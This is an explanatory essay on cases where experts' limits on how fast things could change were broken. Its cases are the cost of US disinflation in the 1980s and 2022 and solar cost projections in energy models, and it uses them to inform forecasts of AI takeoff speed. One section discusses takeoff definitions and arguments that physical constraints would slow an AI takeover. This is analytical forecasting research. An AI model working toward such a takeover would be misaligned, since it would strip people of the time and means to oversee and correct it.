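# When experts were wrong about how fast things can change, and what that implies for AI takeoff

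## What does it mean to say that something can change only so fast?

Forecasters use "speed limit" to mean a claim that some quantity cannot change faster than a given rate. Economists have made such claims about how quickly a country can bring down inflation, energy modellers about how quickly solar panels can get cheaper, and natural scientists about how abruptly a climate can shift. Some of these limits held, but others failed by a wide margin. The failures bear on the current dispute about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

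A softer version of the claim is the conditional speed limit, under which faster change is possible but only with a specific, very large sacrifice. For example, an economist sets a conditional speed limit by saying that inflation can fall quickly only if the country accepts a deep recession.

In policy, a speed limit is a rule that restrains people who could otherwise go faster, whereas a forecaster's speed limit is a claim about what is possible. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, mentions limits on monthly capability gains as a rule that legislators or companies could adopt. The two meanings overlap when forecasters expect slow change because of regulation, which limits speed only as long as regulators enforce it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI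 as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that safety concerns already slow the use of AI in highly consequential tasks, and that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution.

### Rates and levels

A ceiling is the highest level a quantity can reach, and a speed limit is the fastest it can move toward that level. For bacteria in a dish, the amount of food sets the ceiling, and the time a cell needs to divide sets the speed limit. A bigger dish raises the ceiling but doesn't change the speed limit.

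Ord distinguishes two kinds of speed limit by the shape each would give to a graph of AI capability. A maximum on the absolute gain per year bends the graph towards a straight sloping line. A maximum on the percentage gain per year bends it towards an exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper because capability multiplies by the same factor every year. The percentage limit permits far more growth in the long run. After fifty years, a quantity that starts at 100 can reach 600 if it can gain at most 10 units a year, but about 11,700 if it can gain at most 10% a year.

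Evidence of a limit on how far something can change doesn't show that there is a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose an engineer proves that a solar panel can never cost less than the glass and silicon in it. That proof establishes a minimum price, but it doesn't rule out reaching that price next year. Energy models include both kinds of limit. A floor cost is the lowest price the model allows for a technology, and a deployment cap is the maximum growth rate for the amount people install.

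### Compounding

A constant annual rate compounds because each year's change applies to the previous year's value. After *n* years, a quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting value, and a price that falls by a fraction *d* each year is (1 − *d*)ⁿ times its starting value.

A price that falls 2.6% a year keeps 97.4% of its value each year, so after a decade it is at 77% of its starting level (0.974¹⁰ ≈ 0.77). At 15% a year, it is at 20% (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Adding the yearly percentages instead of compounding them would give an impossible fall of 150% in the faster case. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) gives 2.6% as the average of 2,905 model projections for the yearly fall in the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020, and 15% as the actual yearly fall in solar costs.

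Doubling and halving times express the same information but are easier to picture. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), which is about 70 divided by the percentage when the rate is small. The price that falls 2.6% a year takes 26 years to halve, and the one that falls 15% takes a little over four.

Most people underestimate compound growth when they are given only a percentage rate. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities and none from subjects such as mathematics or physics, to imagine an epidemic that began with 974 cases and to guess, without a calculator, how many there would be after thirty days. They told 116 of the participants that cases grew by 26% a day. The right answer is about a million, but this group's median guess was 15,000. The other 111 were told that cases doubled every three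 days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000, still much too low but seventeen times as high. More than four fifths of each group believed that most other participants had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Experts who run models don't rely on intuition for the arithmetic, so the experiment cannot by itself explain why a computer's projection is too low, but it may help explain why such a projection looks reasonable to the people who check it.

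### Two curves that link speed to volume and time

Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, the cost of one unit falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Cost is proportional to *x*⁻ᵇ, where *x* is cumulative production, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. If cost falls 20% per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. In a Moore's-law forecast, which is simpler, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how many units are made.

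While production grows exponentially, the two rules predict the same path for cost, and Way and colleagues report that they have forecast about equally well in tests on past data. Their predictions differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. With a 20% fall per doubling, cost drops by 10.6% a year if cumulative production doubles every two years, but by only 2.2% a year if it doubles every ten. A modeller who relies on an experience curve and caps the growth of production therefore also caps how fast cost can fall, perhaps without stating any limit on cost. However, according to Way and colleagues, after inflation the costs of the great majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat, and coal, oil and gas sell for about what they did 140 years ago.

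A product usually spreads along an adoption curve, or S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the market fills. The standard equation for this curve is the logistic equation, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 − *A*/*L*), where *A* is the amount in use, *k* the early growth rate and *L* the ceiling. When *A* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Absolute growth peaks at *kL*/4, when *A* reaches half the ceiling, and then declines. So an expert who says that a product "can only spread so fast" might mean that *k*, the peak growth or *L* is low, and data could refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

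The ceiling, *L*, is hard to estimate from early data. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimates of *L* often shift a great deal as new observations come in. Curves fitted to the early years tend to miss the coming slowdown and overestimate *L*. Curves fitted just after a first slowdown can underestimate it, because in many countries a policy change sets off a second burst of growth.

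Solar energy is an example of the overshoot. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond noted that solar had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, doubling about every two years, yet supplied only about 0.22% of the world's primary energy in 2014. Extending the trend took its share to 20% in 2027. They offered this only as an extrapolation, to show that a tiny share can hide fast growth. It will miss by a long way. The central projection of Jakhmola and colleagues is that solar panels will supply about 12% of the world's electricity in 2030, and electricity is only part of energy use. Forecasters can go wrong by assuming either that fast growth must stop soon or that it will not slow.

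### How strong the claim is and what it rests on

The strongest claim is a stated maximum, in which an expert says that a rate above some figure cannot happen. The outer edge of a range of forecasts is a weaker claim. None of the 2,905 solar projections reached 6% a year, but that alone does not show that anybody thought 6% impossible. Ten forecasters may all give 3% as their best guess while each thinks 10% is possible, and a chart of their guesses will seem to show agreement on a limit that none of them believes in. The weakest claim is a central forecast, a single best guess with no statement about how far off it might be. Good central forecasts are too low about as often as they are too high, so a miss is ordinary unless it is very large.

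Limits also differ in what they are based on. A few follow from a law of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance a civilisation can spread from its own star grows at most in proportion to time, and the volume of space it holds grows at most with the cube of time. Ord uses this to argue that growth beyond the solar system would be slow compared with exponential growth. Limits like this hardly ever fail, but they are usually so far above present rates that they rule out very little.

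Many more claims about speed limits rest on a parameter estimated from past data, such as the output a country loses when it lowers inflation, or the fastest growth in wind power that any country has achieved. Such an estimate is less reliable when the case at hand differs from the past. If a new policy changes how people behave, the old figure may no longer apply.

Floor costs and deployment caps are constraints set by the modeller. Way and colleagues explain that they serve a practical purpose. In many energy models, cheaper solar panels lead to more installation, which makes panels cheaper still, and without a limit the models would project growth faster than is physically or socially plausible. But it is hard to know where the limit should be, so modellers choose a number, which then shapes the result. A reader who sees only the output can easily mistake this assumption for a finding.

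The last ground is lack of precedent, the argument that something probably can't happen faster because nobody has seen it do so. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on this argument when they point out that factories took decades to gain much from electricity and infer that AI will also take decades to spread. Lack of precedent is evidence, and it is stronger when there are more comparable cases. But it can't show that a faster change is impossible, since every record speed was unprecedented when it was set.

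### Priors and AI takeoff

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence on it. Evidence then changes that probability by an amount that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. A history of changes that happened faster than experts thought possible could be used to set the prior that an expert's limit will fail, or as evidence about one particular limit.

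AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and its speed depends on how long that takes. (Writers on adoption curves also use "take-off", for the moment when a product's erratic early growth turns steady.) *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period, which means growth of about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic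 value, to when it could readily automate all of them. Most economists would consider even Christiano's slow takeoff astonishingly fast, and one author's use of "slow takeoff" may contradict another's.

Much of the disagreement about AI risk is about this speed. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect human-level AI soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, name the speed of capability gains and the speed of adoption as two of the three questions that divide forecasters. People who expect slow change often argue that something limits its speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists proposed bottlenecks in computing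 power, in the physical world and in knowledge among the standard criticisms of fast takeoff. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of people who differ over AI risk, records two speakers who believe that physical and infrastructural constraints rule out a fast takeover, so society will have time to observe, debate and respond. If the constraints are looser than the speakers believe, society will have less time. This is why past limits are worth studying, provided that the comparison is with real limits and not with every forecast that was too low.

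### Four tests for a broken limit

The first test is whether the experts stated the limit in advance, in a dated document. After a surprise, people tend to remember that everyone had thought it impossible, and accounts written afterward by the winners of an argument are poor evidence of what the losers believed.

The next question is whether most experts in the field shared the view. For almost any wrong claim, it is easy to find one confident professor who believed it. Surveys, official assessments, comparisons of several teams' models and the absence of prominent dissent at the time are better evidence.

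An expert who says "at most" or "cannot" is stating a limit, while one who says "we expect" is giving a best guess. Many experts do both in the same text. Narayanan and Kapoor write of "speed limits" at every stage of AI's progress, and of "hard limits" on how fast AI can acquire some kinds of knowledge, yet they describe their overall picture as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Very fast change would contradict their limits, but change moderately faster than their median might only fall in the upper half of their range. Energy modellers usually call their outputs projections to signal that nobody should read them as forecasts, which makes it harder to say that they failed.

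The fourth test is the size of the overrun, which is the actual rate of change divided by the fastest rate the experts allowed for, or by their central forecast if they stated no limit. The denominator matters a great deal. Solar costs fell about 5.8 times as fast as the average projection, but only 2.5 times as fast as a rate of 6%, which no projection reached. The measure matters too. If we compare prices instead of rates, the average projected price after ten years was a bit less than four times the actual one. If experts gave a minimum time instead of a maximum rate, the overrun is that minimum divided by the actual time, so a vaccine that takes two years when experts said at least ten has an overrun of five. When we compare rates, the two rates must cover the same span, because one very fast year does not break a limit on a ten-year average.

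## Why did economists think inflation could fall only slowly or at great cost?

Around 1980, many prominent American economists believed that the United States could lower inflation, the yearly rise in the general level of prices, only over many years or at an enormous cost in lost output. A fall in inflation is called disinflation, and during it prices keep rising, but more slowly. The economists' belief was a conditional speed limit, and it makes a good first case because several of them published estimates of the cost before the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had brought inflation down. Forty years later, forecasters used a milder version of the same reasoning to predict how the inflation of 2021 and 2022 would end.

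### How slow-moving prices lead to lost output

Economists reasoned from the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. The economist A. W. Phillips described it for British wages in 1958. When workers are scarce, employers outbid each other for them and pass the higher wages on to customers. Wages and prices rise more slowly when many people are looking for work. Inflation holds steady at a level of unemployment in between, called the natural rate. To lower inflation, a central bank therefore raises interest rates, which weakens spending and keeps unemployment above the natural rate until inflation has come down.

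How long this takes depends on inertia, the tendency of inflation to stay near its recent level. Many American unions had three-year wage contracts that expired at different times, so workers bargaining in one year tried to catch up with raises that others had won a year or two before. Economists also thought that firms and workers predicted inflation by extrapolating from the past. Mankiw, in *The Inexorable and Mysterious Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*, describes a consensus among central bankers and monetary economists that tighter money raises unemployment for a while and lowers inflation only later and gradually. He calls this pattern a puzzle because the standard models of price setting cannot reproduce it, so the belief in inertia rested more on past data than on theory.

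Gordon (1982), in *Why Stopping Inflation May Be Costly*, uses a small model to show how inertia turns into lost output. Growth in total spending, measured in dollars, is the sum of inflation and the growth of real output. If the central bank cuts spending growth by ten points and inflation falls by only four in the first year, output growth must fall by the other six. In the model,

*p*ₜ = *a y*ₜ + *β Q*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *a*) *p*ₜ₋₁

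where *p* is inflation, *y* is spending growth beyond the normal growth of output, and *Q* is the percentage by which output is above its trend (negative when it is below). The number *a* is the share of a change in spending growth that shows up in inflation at once, and *β* is the pull that idle workers and factories exert on inflation a year later.

Suppose inflation is 10%, *a* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.2, and the central bank cuts *y* from 10% to zero and keeps it there. In the first year inflation is 0.6 × 10 = 6%, and output falls 6% below trend. In the second year inflation is 0.6 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.4%, and output is 8.4% below trend. Inflation is about zero by the third year, but output doesn't return to trend until the eighth, and by then the shortfalls add up to about 35% of one year's output. If *a* is only 0.1, the value Gordon attributes to pessimists, they add up to about 77%. Gordon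 also tried a gradual policy that cut spending growth by two points a year. With *a* at 0.4, output fell at most 6.7% below trend, but inflation took two years longer to reach zero.

The sacrifice ratio summarizes all this as the output lost, in per cent of one year's output, for each percentage point by which inflation falls. It is about 3.5 in the first example and 7.7 in the second. The ratio doesn't include time, but it limits how fast inflation can fall once we specify how much output a country will give up each year. With a ratio of 10, a country that tolerates output 5% below normal can lower inflation by half a point a year, so a fall of nine points takes eighteen years. To do it in four, the country would have to keep output more than 22% below normal throughout, a slump comparable to the Great Depression.

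### The estimates of 1978 to 1982

In 1978 Arthur Okun, an economist at the Brookings Institution, summarised six papers on the American economy. Fischer (1984), in *Contracts, Credibility, and Disinflation*, quotes his conclusion that lowering basic inflation by one percentage point would cost 10% of a year's gross national product (GNP, a measure of total output), within a range of 6% to 18%. Gordon and King (1982), in *The Output Cost of Disinflation in Traditional and Vector Autoregressive Models*, estimated about half that cost after including several ways money affects prices that earlier studies had often left out.

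James Tobin of Yale put the same idea in terms of time. He wrote *Stabilization Policy Ten Years After* (1980) when inflation was seven points higher than a decade before and unemployment was 7% and rising. In his simulation, the government slows the growth of total spending from 12% a year to 2% over ten years, starting in early 1980. Inflation in each quarter equals average inflation over the previous eight quarters, minus an amount that depends on how far unemployment is above 6%. Unemployment peaks above 10% after seven years and takes more than twelve years to return to 6%, as the critical blog post *More Historical Fiction* (2015) points out.

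Thomas Sargent, then at the University of Minnesota and the Minneapolis Fed, thought such estimates were wrong in principle. *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent 1982) disputed a widely cited claim that each point of disinflation would cost the United States $220 billion. That is 8.8% of a year's output in a $2,500 billion economy, close to Okun's figure. Sargent accepted that inflation looked sluggish, but he attributed this to government policy. People expected high inflation because they expected the government to keep running large deficits and creating money. When the central bank tightened for a few months, they assumed it would soon relent and kept raising wages and prices.

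This is a case of the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Firms and workers act according to the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy regime can fail under another. Okun's ratio came from decades in which the Fed had often tightened and then given up. At best it measured how people respond to a tightening they don't expect to last, so it couldn't be used to predict their response to one they believed in. Sargent therefore expected a credible change of regime to stop inflation much faster and at a much lower cost, although he added that economists had no reliable model of how fast or at what cost. Gordon and King answered the critique by pointing out that their equation for inflation had stayed stable over a period in which the Fed had considerably changed its responses to output and inflation.

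### Four inflations that stopped abruptly

Sargent's evidence came from Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany in the early 1920s. The Austrian government still employed many officials of the empire it had lost, paid for food relief and unemployment benefits, and covered more than half of its spending by borrowing newly printed money from the central bank. An index of the retail prices of 52 goods, set at 100 for January 1921, reached 942 that December, 4,830 in July 1922 and 20,090 in September. The rapid rise then stopped, and by December 1922 the index had slipped to 17,409. In September 1923 it stood at 20,955, only 4% higher than a year before.

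In late August 1922 the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, began serious talks about rescuing Austria's finances, and the Austrian currency stopped falling within days. The central bank kept printing money, and its notes in circulation grew more than sixfold between August 1922 and the end of 1924, but the outlook for the budget had changed. In October Austria signed an agreement that brought it a large foreign loan. In return it accepted a foreign commissioner, promised to balance its budget and dismiss 100,000 state employees, and set up a new central bank that could lend to the government only against gold or foreign assets.

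Unemployment did rise in Austria, where Sargent reports that the number of people on state unemployment benefit went from 8,700 in December 1921 to 167,000 in March 1923, then fell to 76,000 by November 1923. He could not tell how much of the rise came from the end of inflation rather than the break-up of the empire, but he called the cost minor compared with $220 billion for each percentage point of inflation. To test this, Wicker (1986), in *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy*, constructed monthly unemployment rates and found peaks of 7% in Austria, at least 12% in Hungary and almost 13% in Poland.

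The historian Harold James also rejects the idea that hyperinflation could be ended almost painlessly. In *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*, James (2024) finds that ending it caused substantial hardship, above all recession and unemployment, and that governments usually had to give up some sovereignty to get foreign help. Poland tried to stabilize its currency without that help in 1924. The new currency was falling again by late 1925, and the next government cut pensions by 35% and dismissed 25,000 railway workers.

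Sargent's cases do show that inflation doesn't always fall slowly, since in Austria it went from several hundred per cent a year (and for a time thousands) to almost nothing in about a month. But they are much weaker evidence about the cost of lowering inflation from 10% to 3%. When inflation falls by thousands of points, even a severe recession means very little lost output per point, so the comparison with $220 billion favours Sargent's side from the start. Very high inflation also eliminates the long contracts that make ordinary inflation slow to fall, because few people will agree to a fixed wage in a currency that loses half its value in a month.

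The United States also had a milder example. Gordon shows that inflation there fell from about 20% to below −20% between early 1920 and late 1921, while output fell only 8% relative to trend. Lower prices absorbed about 85% of the drop in spending. Price changes absorbed far less in most other periods, and Gordon treated the episode as an aberration. So an economist in 1980 had precedents for fast disinflation, but also reasons to doubt that they applied.

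### What the Volcker disinflation cost

Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and soon let interest rates rise to nearly 20%. According to *Expectations, Learning and the Costs of Disinflation*, a 1997 Fed paper, inflation was above 16% in the first quarter of 1980 and averaged 3.5% from 1983 to the autumn of 1996. But the recession was deep, and unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, the highest rate since the 1930s.

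Measuring the output lost to disinflation requires an estimate of what output would have been without it. Ball (1994), in *What Determines the Sacrifice Ratio?*, devised a single method that he could apply to many countries. He smoothed consumer price inflation with a nine-quarter moving average and looked for large falls from a peak to a trough. He assumed that output was normal at the inflation peak and again four quarters after the trough, drew a straight line between these points on a logarithmic scale, and added up the gaps between the line and actual output. For the United States, trend inflation fell by 8.83 points from 12.1% between early 1980 and late 1983, and the sacrifice ratio was 1.83.

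The total loss was therefore about 16% of one year's output. Okun's ratio implies 88% for the same fall in inflation, and even the cheap end of his range implies 53%. Put the other way round, a loss of 16% should have bought a fall of 1.6 points, and the actual fall was 5.5 times as large. (A footnote by other economists suggests that Ball's ratios are in quarters of a year's output, which would make the loss four times smaller still. But Ball obtained almost the same ratio, 1.94, from annual data, so 1.83 is very probably in years.)

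Other economists measured a higher cost. Mankiw, as Ball reports, used the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the country produces, and found that inflation fell by only 6.7 points between 1981 and 1985. He took 6% as the natural rate of unemployment and added up the excess over four years, which came to 9.5 points. Then he multiplied by two, because a rule of thumb known as Okun's law says that each extra point of unemployment goes with about 2% less output. That gives a loss of 19%, and 19 divided by 6.7 is 2.8. Ball's ratio is lower partly because consumer prices slowed down more than the deflator, and partly because he assumed that output was back to normal by the end of 1984, while others counted losses through 1985. Ball also lists estimates by Alan Blinder, Jeffrey Sachs and Palle Schelde-Andersen. The overrun depends heavily on whose measure we use:

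| Measure of the actual cost | Sacrifice ratio | Overrun against Okun (10) | Overrun against Gordon and King (about 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelde-Andersen | 1.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Ball | 1.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Mankiw | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Sachs | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Blinder | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Okun's central estimate was too high on every measure. Gordon and King were also too pessimistic on most measures, but nearly right on Blinder's. The ratio is still hard to estimate. *The Cost Of Disinflation*, an article from the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics, cites later work by Stephen Cecchetti and Robert Rich whose estimates for the United States range from about 1 to nearly 10, depending on the specification.

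Ball's figures make it doubtful that Sargent was right and that a credible new regime let inflation fall with little lost output. His method gives a ratio of 2.9 for the American disinflation of 1969–71 and 2.4 for that of 1974–76, both of which ended before Okun published his survey. Volcker's disinflation lost only about a quarter less output per point of inflation than the previous one, so most of the gap between Okun's 10 and Ball's figure for Volcker already appears in the earlier episodes. Part of the gap arises because Okun's sources estimated a Phillips curve from many years of data, which forces the trade-off to be the same in a disinflation as in any other fluctuation. Part may arise because Okun asked about a lasting fall in inflation, and the fall of 1974–76 did not last. Fischer concluded in 1984 that the disinflation had been somewhat faster and had caused somewhat smaller losses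 than earlier estimates suggested, but that a simple model with ordinary wage contracts could account for those losses. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Lessons from History for Successful Disinflation*, find no evidence that a stronger commitment by the Fed directly lowered the inflation people expected. In their account, commitment mattered because a weakly committed Fed gave up too early.

The record contradicts the common advice that lowering inflation slowly loses the least output. Ball measured the output lost per point of inflation reduction in 28 disinflations across nine countries. This ratio was positive in 27 of them, meaning output was lost, but it was never higher than 3.6. It was also lower when inflation fell faster. The fitted ratio was 1.8 when inflation fell by a quarter of a point per quarter, and 0.7 when it fell by a full point. Drops in oil prices could produce this pattern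 by themselves, since they make a disinflation look both faster and less harmful to output. To check for this, Ball split the data at 1972, after which such shocks became larger. In the quarterly data, the pattern was about equally strong in both halves.

Okun, Tobin, and Gordon and King all wrote before the outcome was known. Most economists expected disinflation to hurt, but they disagreed on how much. Gordon and King halved Okun's figure, while Sargent and William Fellner argued that a credible policy would cost far less. Okun's range of costs was a conditional limit, and it was wrong because the actual cost fell below even the bottom of the range. Tobin's simulation is a weaker kind of claim, because it traced the effects of one gradual policy. His plan slowed spending by one point a year, whereas trend inflation fell by 2.4 points a year under Volcker's much harsher policy. Cochrane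 suggests in *Historical Fiction* (2015) that a harsher contraction in Tobin's own model might have sent the economy down the same curve faster. If so, Tobin misjudged what the Fed would do more than how the economy would respond.

Forecasters also kept overestimating inflation once it had begun to fall. Gavin and Dewald report in *The Effect of Disinflationary Policies on Monetary Velocity* that models and forecasters systematically predicted too much inflation in the 1980s, and they link these errors to an unexpected decline in how often each dollar changed hands.

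### From "transitory" to a predicted recession

In 2021 forecasters made the opposite mistake. Prices began to rise quickly that February, and most forecasters expected the surge to fade by itself. Fed officials called it "transitory" for much of the year. In December 2021, the median member of the Fed's rate-setting committee expected to raise the interest rate by 0.75 percentage points over the next year, and the highest projection was 1.25 (Cecchetti, Feroli and colleagues, *Managing Disinflations*, 2023). The actual increase was 4.25 points. Inflation on the index the Fed targets peaked at 7.1% in June 2022.

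The choice of past data contributed a lot to this error. Cecchetti and colleagues found that Phillips curves fitted only to the calm years from 1985 to 2019 predicted the surge less well than curves fitted to a longer period that included the 1970s. Data from a time of stable inflation contained little information about how quickly inflation could rise.

After inflation surged, several prominent economists expected it to fall as it had in the 1970s and 1980s. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in a speech in London in June 2022 that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5%. He gave as equivalents five years at 6%, two years at 7.5%, or one year at 10%. Each of these adds up to five point-years of unemployment above 5%, so Summers was in effect using a fixed sacrifice ratio, under which bringing inflation down faster would require higher unemployment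 for a shorter time, but the same total. In April 2022, Alex Domash and Summers had pointed out that since 1955 a recession had always followed within two years when inflation was above 4% and unemployment below 5%.

The most thorough version of the argument came from Cecchetti and colleagues, who examined 17 large disinflations since 1950 in the United States, Canada, Germany and Britain. They found no case in which a central bank had caused a large disinflation without a recession or a substantial sacrifice. They measured the sacrifice as the rise in unemployment for each point inflation fell, and the median for American inflation excluding food and energy was about 1.5. Inflation still had more than two points to fall, so they reasoned that unemployment could rise by over three points, to above 6.5%. Their simulations were less pessimistic, but still implied at least a mild recession if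 inflation was to reach 2% by the end of 2025.

The exception among the 17 cases was 1951 to 1953, when American inflation fell by more than five points and unemployment rose by only about 0.3 points for each point of that decline. Shortages at the start of the Korean War had pushed prices up, price controls then helped bring inflation down, and the Fed tightened only after most of the fall. Cecchetti and colleagues left this case out of their sample of disinflations caused by central banks, which made sense given their question, but several observers at the time thought it was the best comparison for 2022.

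The optimists included the people who set the policy. In December 2022, few members of the Fed's committee projected that output would fall or that unemployment would reach 5%. That July, Fed governor Christopher Waller and economist Andrew Figura had argued that employers could reduce their unusually high number of vacancies without unemployment rising much, an outcome economists call a soft landing. The optimists were right about unemployment, which stayed below 5% and, according to Equitable Growth (2026), was 4.3% in April 2026.

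Other rich countries had a similar experience. *Tradeoffs over Rate Cycles* (Forbes, Ha and Kose, 2025) compared periods of rising interest rates in 24 advanced economies since 1970. In the latest period, inflation fell by a median of 8.5 percentage points from its peak, and the median output loss was 0.4% of a year's GDP. The sacrifice ratio was 0.02 or less in the United States, Britain, Canada and Italy, among others. *Successful vs. Failed Disinflations* (Neely and Cole, 2026) examined more than 100 disinflations in rich countries and found essentially no average output loss in those of 2022–24.

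The loss of 0.4% depends on a statistical filter that keeps estimated normal output close to actual output. Ball had rejected this filter for his own study because it made recessions look too small. With estimates of normal output from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the median loss was larger, at 2%. The choice of estimate also affects the losses for earlier periods, so it is fairer to compare periods using the same method. In the recent period, the median loss divided by the median fall in inflation was about a sixth of its 1970–84 level with the filter, and about two fifths with the OECD's estimates.

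The sacrifice ratio also leaves out the damage inflation does before it falls. A central bank that lets inflation climb higher has further to bring it down, which can lower the ratio. Forbes and colleagues calculate that by the end of 2024 American prices were about 13% higher than if inflation had been a steady 2% since shortly before the Fed started to tighten.

American inflation also had not fallen all the way to the 2% target by December 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *The Dual Mandate in Conflict* puts it at 2.9% that month and attributes about half of the excess to tariffs.

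### Why was the second disinflation so cheap?

The simplest explanation is that the shocks faded. If prices jump because factories close and gas becomes scarce, inflation can fall when supply recovers, without anyone having to lose a job. Econlib's *The Sacrifice Ratio Puzzle* makes this case, provided that people continue to expect low inflation in the long run. Figures from Forbes and colleagues partly support it. Overall inflation fell by a median of 8.5 points, but inflation without food and energy fell by only 3.7, so a large part of the drop came from prices that swing with world supply. However, Forbes and colleagues also found that the sacrifice ratio was unusually low by most measures when they excluded food and energy. Supply problems had raised other prices too, but so had strong demand from government stimulus and low interest rates.

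A second explanation is credibility. By 2021 the central banks of rich countries had kept inflation low for decades, and households and firms may have trusted them to do so again. Forbes and colleagues find that countries with more credible central banks had smaller output losses, larger disinflations and smaller rises in the price level, though they warn that these associations do not prove causation. They measured the reputation a central bank had before a disinflation began, whereas Romer and Romer looked at how committed the Fed was to a particular disinflation, so the two findings need not conflict. A long record of low inflation could shape expectations even if new promises to reduce inflation do little.

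The third explanation is that the Phillips curve bends. When there are far more vacancies than job seekers, a small drop in demand may lower inflation a lot, because employers stop outbidding each other before they start laying people off. When the labour market is slack, the same drop eliminates many jobs and hardly affects prices. A ratio estimated in slack times would then be too pessimistic for 2022. Cecchetti and colleagues found that the slope between unemployment and inflation was more than four times as steep after 2020 as in the two decades before, though this rested on only twelve quarters of data. Their model included such a bend, but they still expected a recession because they thought the economy would reach the flat part of the curve before inflation fell to 2%.

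Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier raised a more basic objection in 2024, that the bend is largely an illusion. They argue that the labour market was tight at the same time as broad supply shocks hit and inflation expectations rose, and that tightness explains little of the inflation once we account for these two. If they are right, the first two explanations cover most of what the third was meant to explain.

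The most direct evidence is for fading supply shocks, at least for food and energy. For the rest of the fall in inflation, the data don't clearly separate the effects of credibility, a bent Phillips curve and the slower recovery of other supplies. These explanations have different implications for how fast inflation can fall. If the Phillips curve bends, economists misestimated the cost of lowering inflation through weaker demand. If supply recovered, their estimate may have been about right for that kind of disinflation, but they applied it to a different kind. How fast a central bank raises interest rates is also a separate question from how fast inflation falls. Forbes and colleagues find that more aggressive rate rises were associated with larger output losses and higher sacrifice ratios, whereas Ball finds lower ratios when inflation itself falls fast, as do Cecchetti and colleagues.

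On the four tests, the second case is weaker than the first. The warnings were public and dated, but the experts were divided, and the Fed's own committee disagreed with the warnings. Summers said what the country needed, which framed his claim as a conditional limit. Cecchetti and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that unemployment "could" rise by more than three points "if history is any guide", and a mild recession was likely in their simulations, so they were making a forecast based on precedent. Unemployment had risen by about 0.8 points by April 2026, from roughly 3.5% at the end of 2022. Their figure of three points was a little under four times the actual rise, though the gap is somewhat smaller if we account for inflation not having fallen all the way to 2%.

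## Why did energy models expect solar panels and batteries to get cheaper so slowly?

The cost of solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues examined had it falling by an average of 2.6% a year. Nine research teams produced these projections for AMPERE, a project that compared many models by running them on the same questions.

The teams published in 2014 but started their cost curves in 2010, so some of their error was about years that had already passed. In 2011 an average solar system cost about $4,010 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2020 dollars. At the average projected rate of decline, it would still have cost about $3,700 in 2014. Even if costs had fallen 6% a year, faster than any team projected, it would have cost about $3,330. It actually cost $2,393. The projections were therefore out of date when they appeared, and are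 poor evidence of what the modellers would have forecast from the latest prices. But solar systems kept getting cheaper at about the same pace for the rest of the decade, so old data explain only part of the error.

### How a model holds back a cheap technology

The nine teams used integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the energy system to the economy and often the climate. Governments and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rely on them to estimate the cost of meeting a climate target. Many of these models calculate the cheapest mix of technologies over several decades, and many assume perfect foresight, so the calculation for 2020 already includes the model's prices for 2050.

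An experience curve causes two problems in such a calculation. Each panel built today makes later panels cheaper, so the cheapest plan may be to build an enormous number at once, and the model puts all investment into solar as soon as it becomes slightly cheaper than its rivals. Real companies would first have to build factories, train installers and wait for permits and power lines, but a simple model leaves out these delays. When costs fall with volume, a model can also have several solutions that are each cheaper than similar plans, and the software may settle on one that isn't the cheapest overall.

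Modellers therefore add constraints. A deployment cap might limit how fast solar capacity can grow or what share of electricity it can supply, which indirectly slows the fall in cost.

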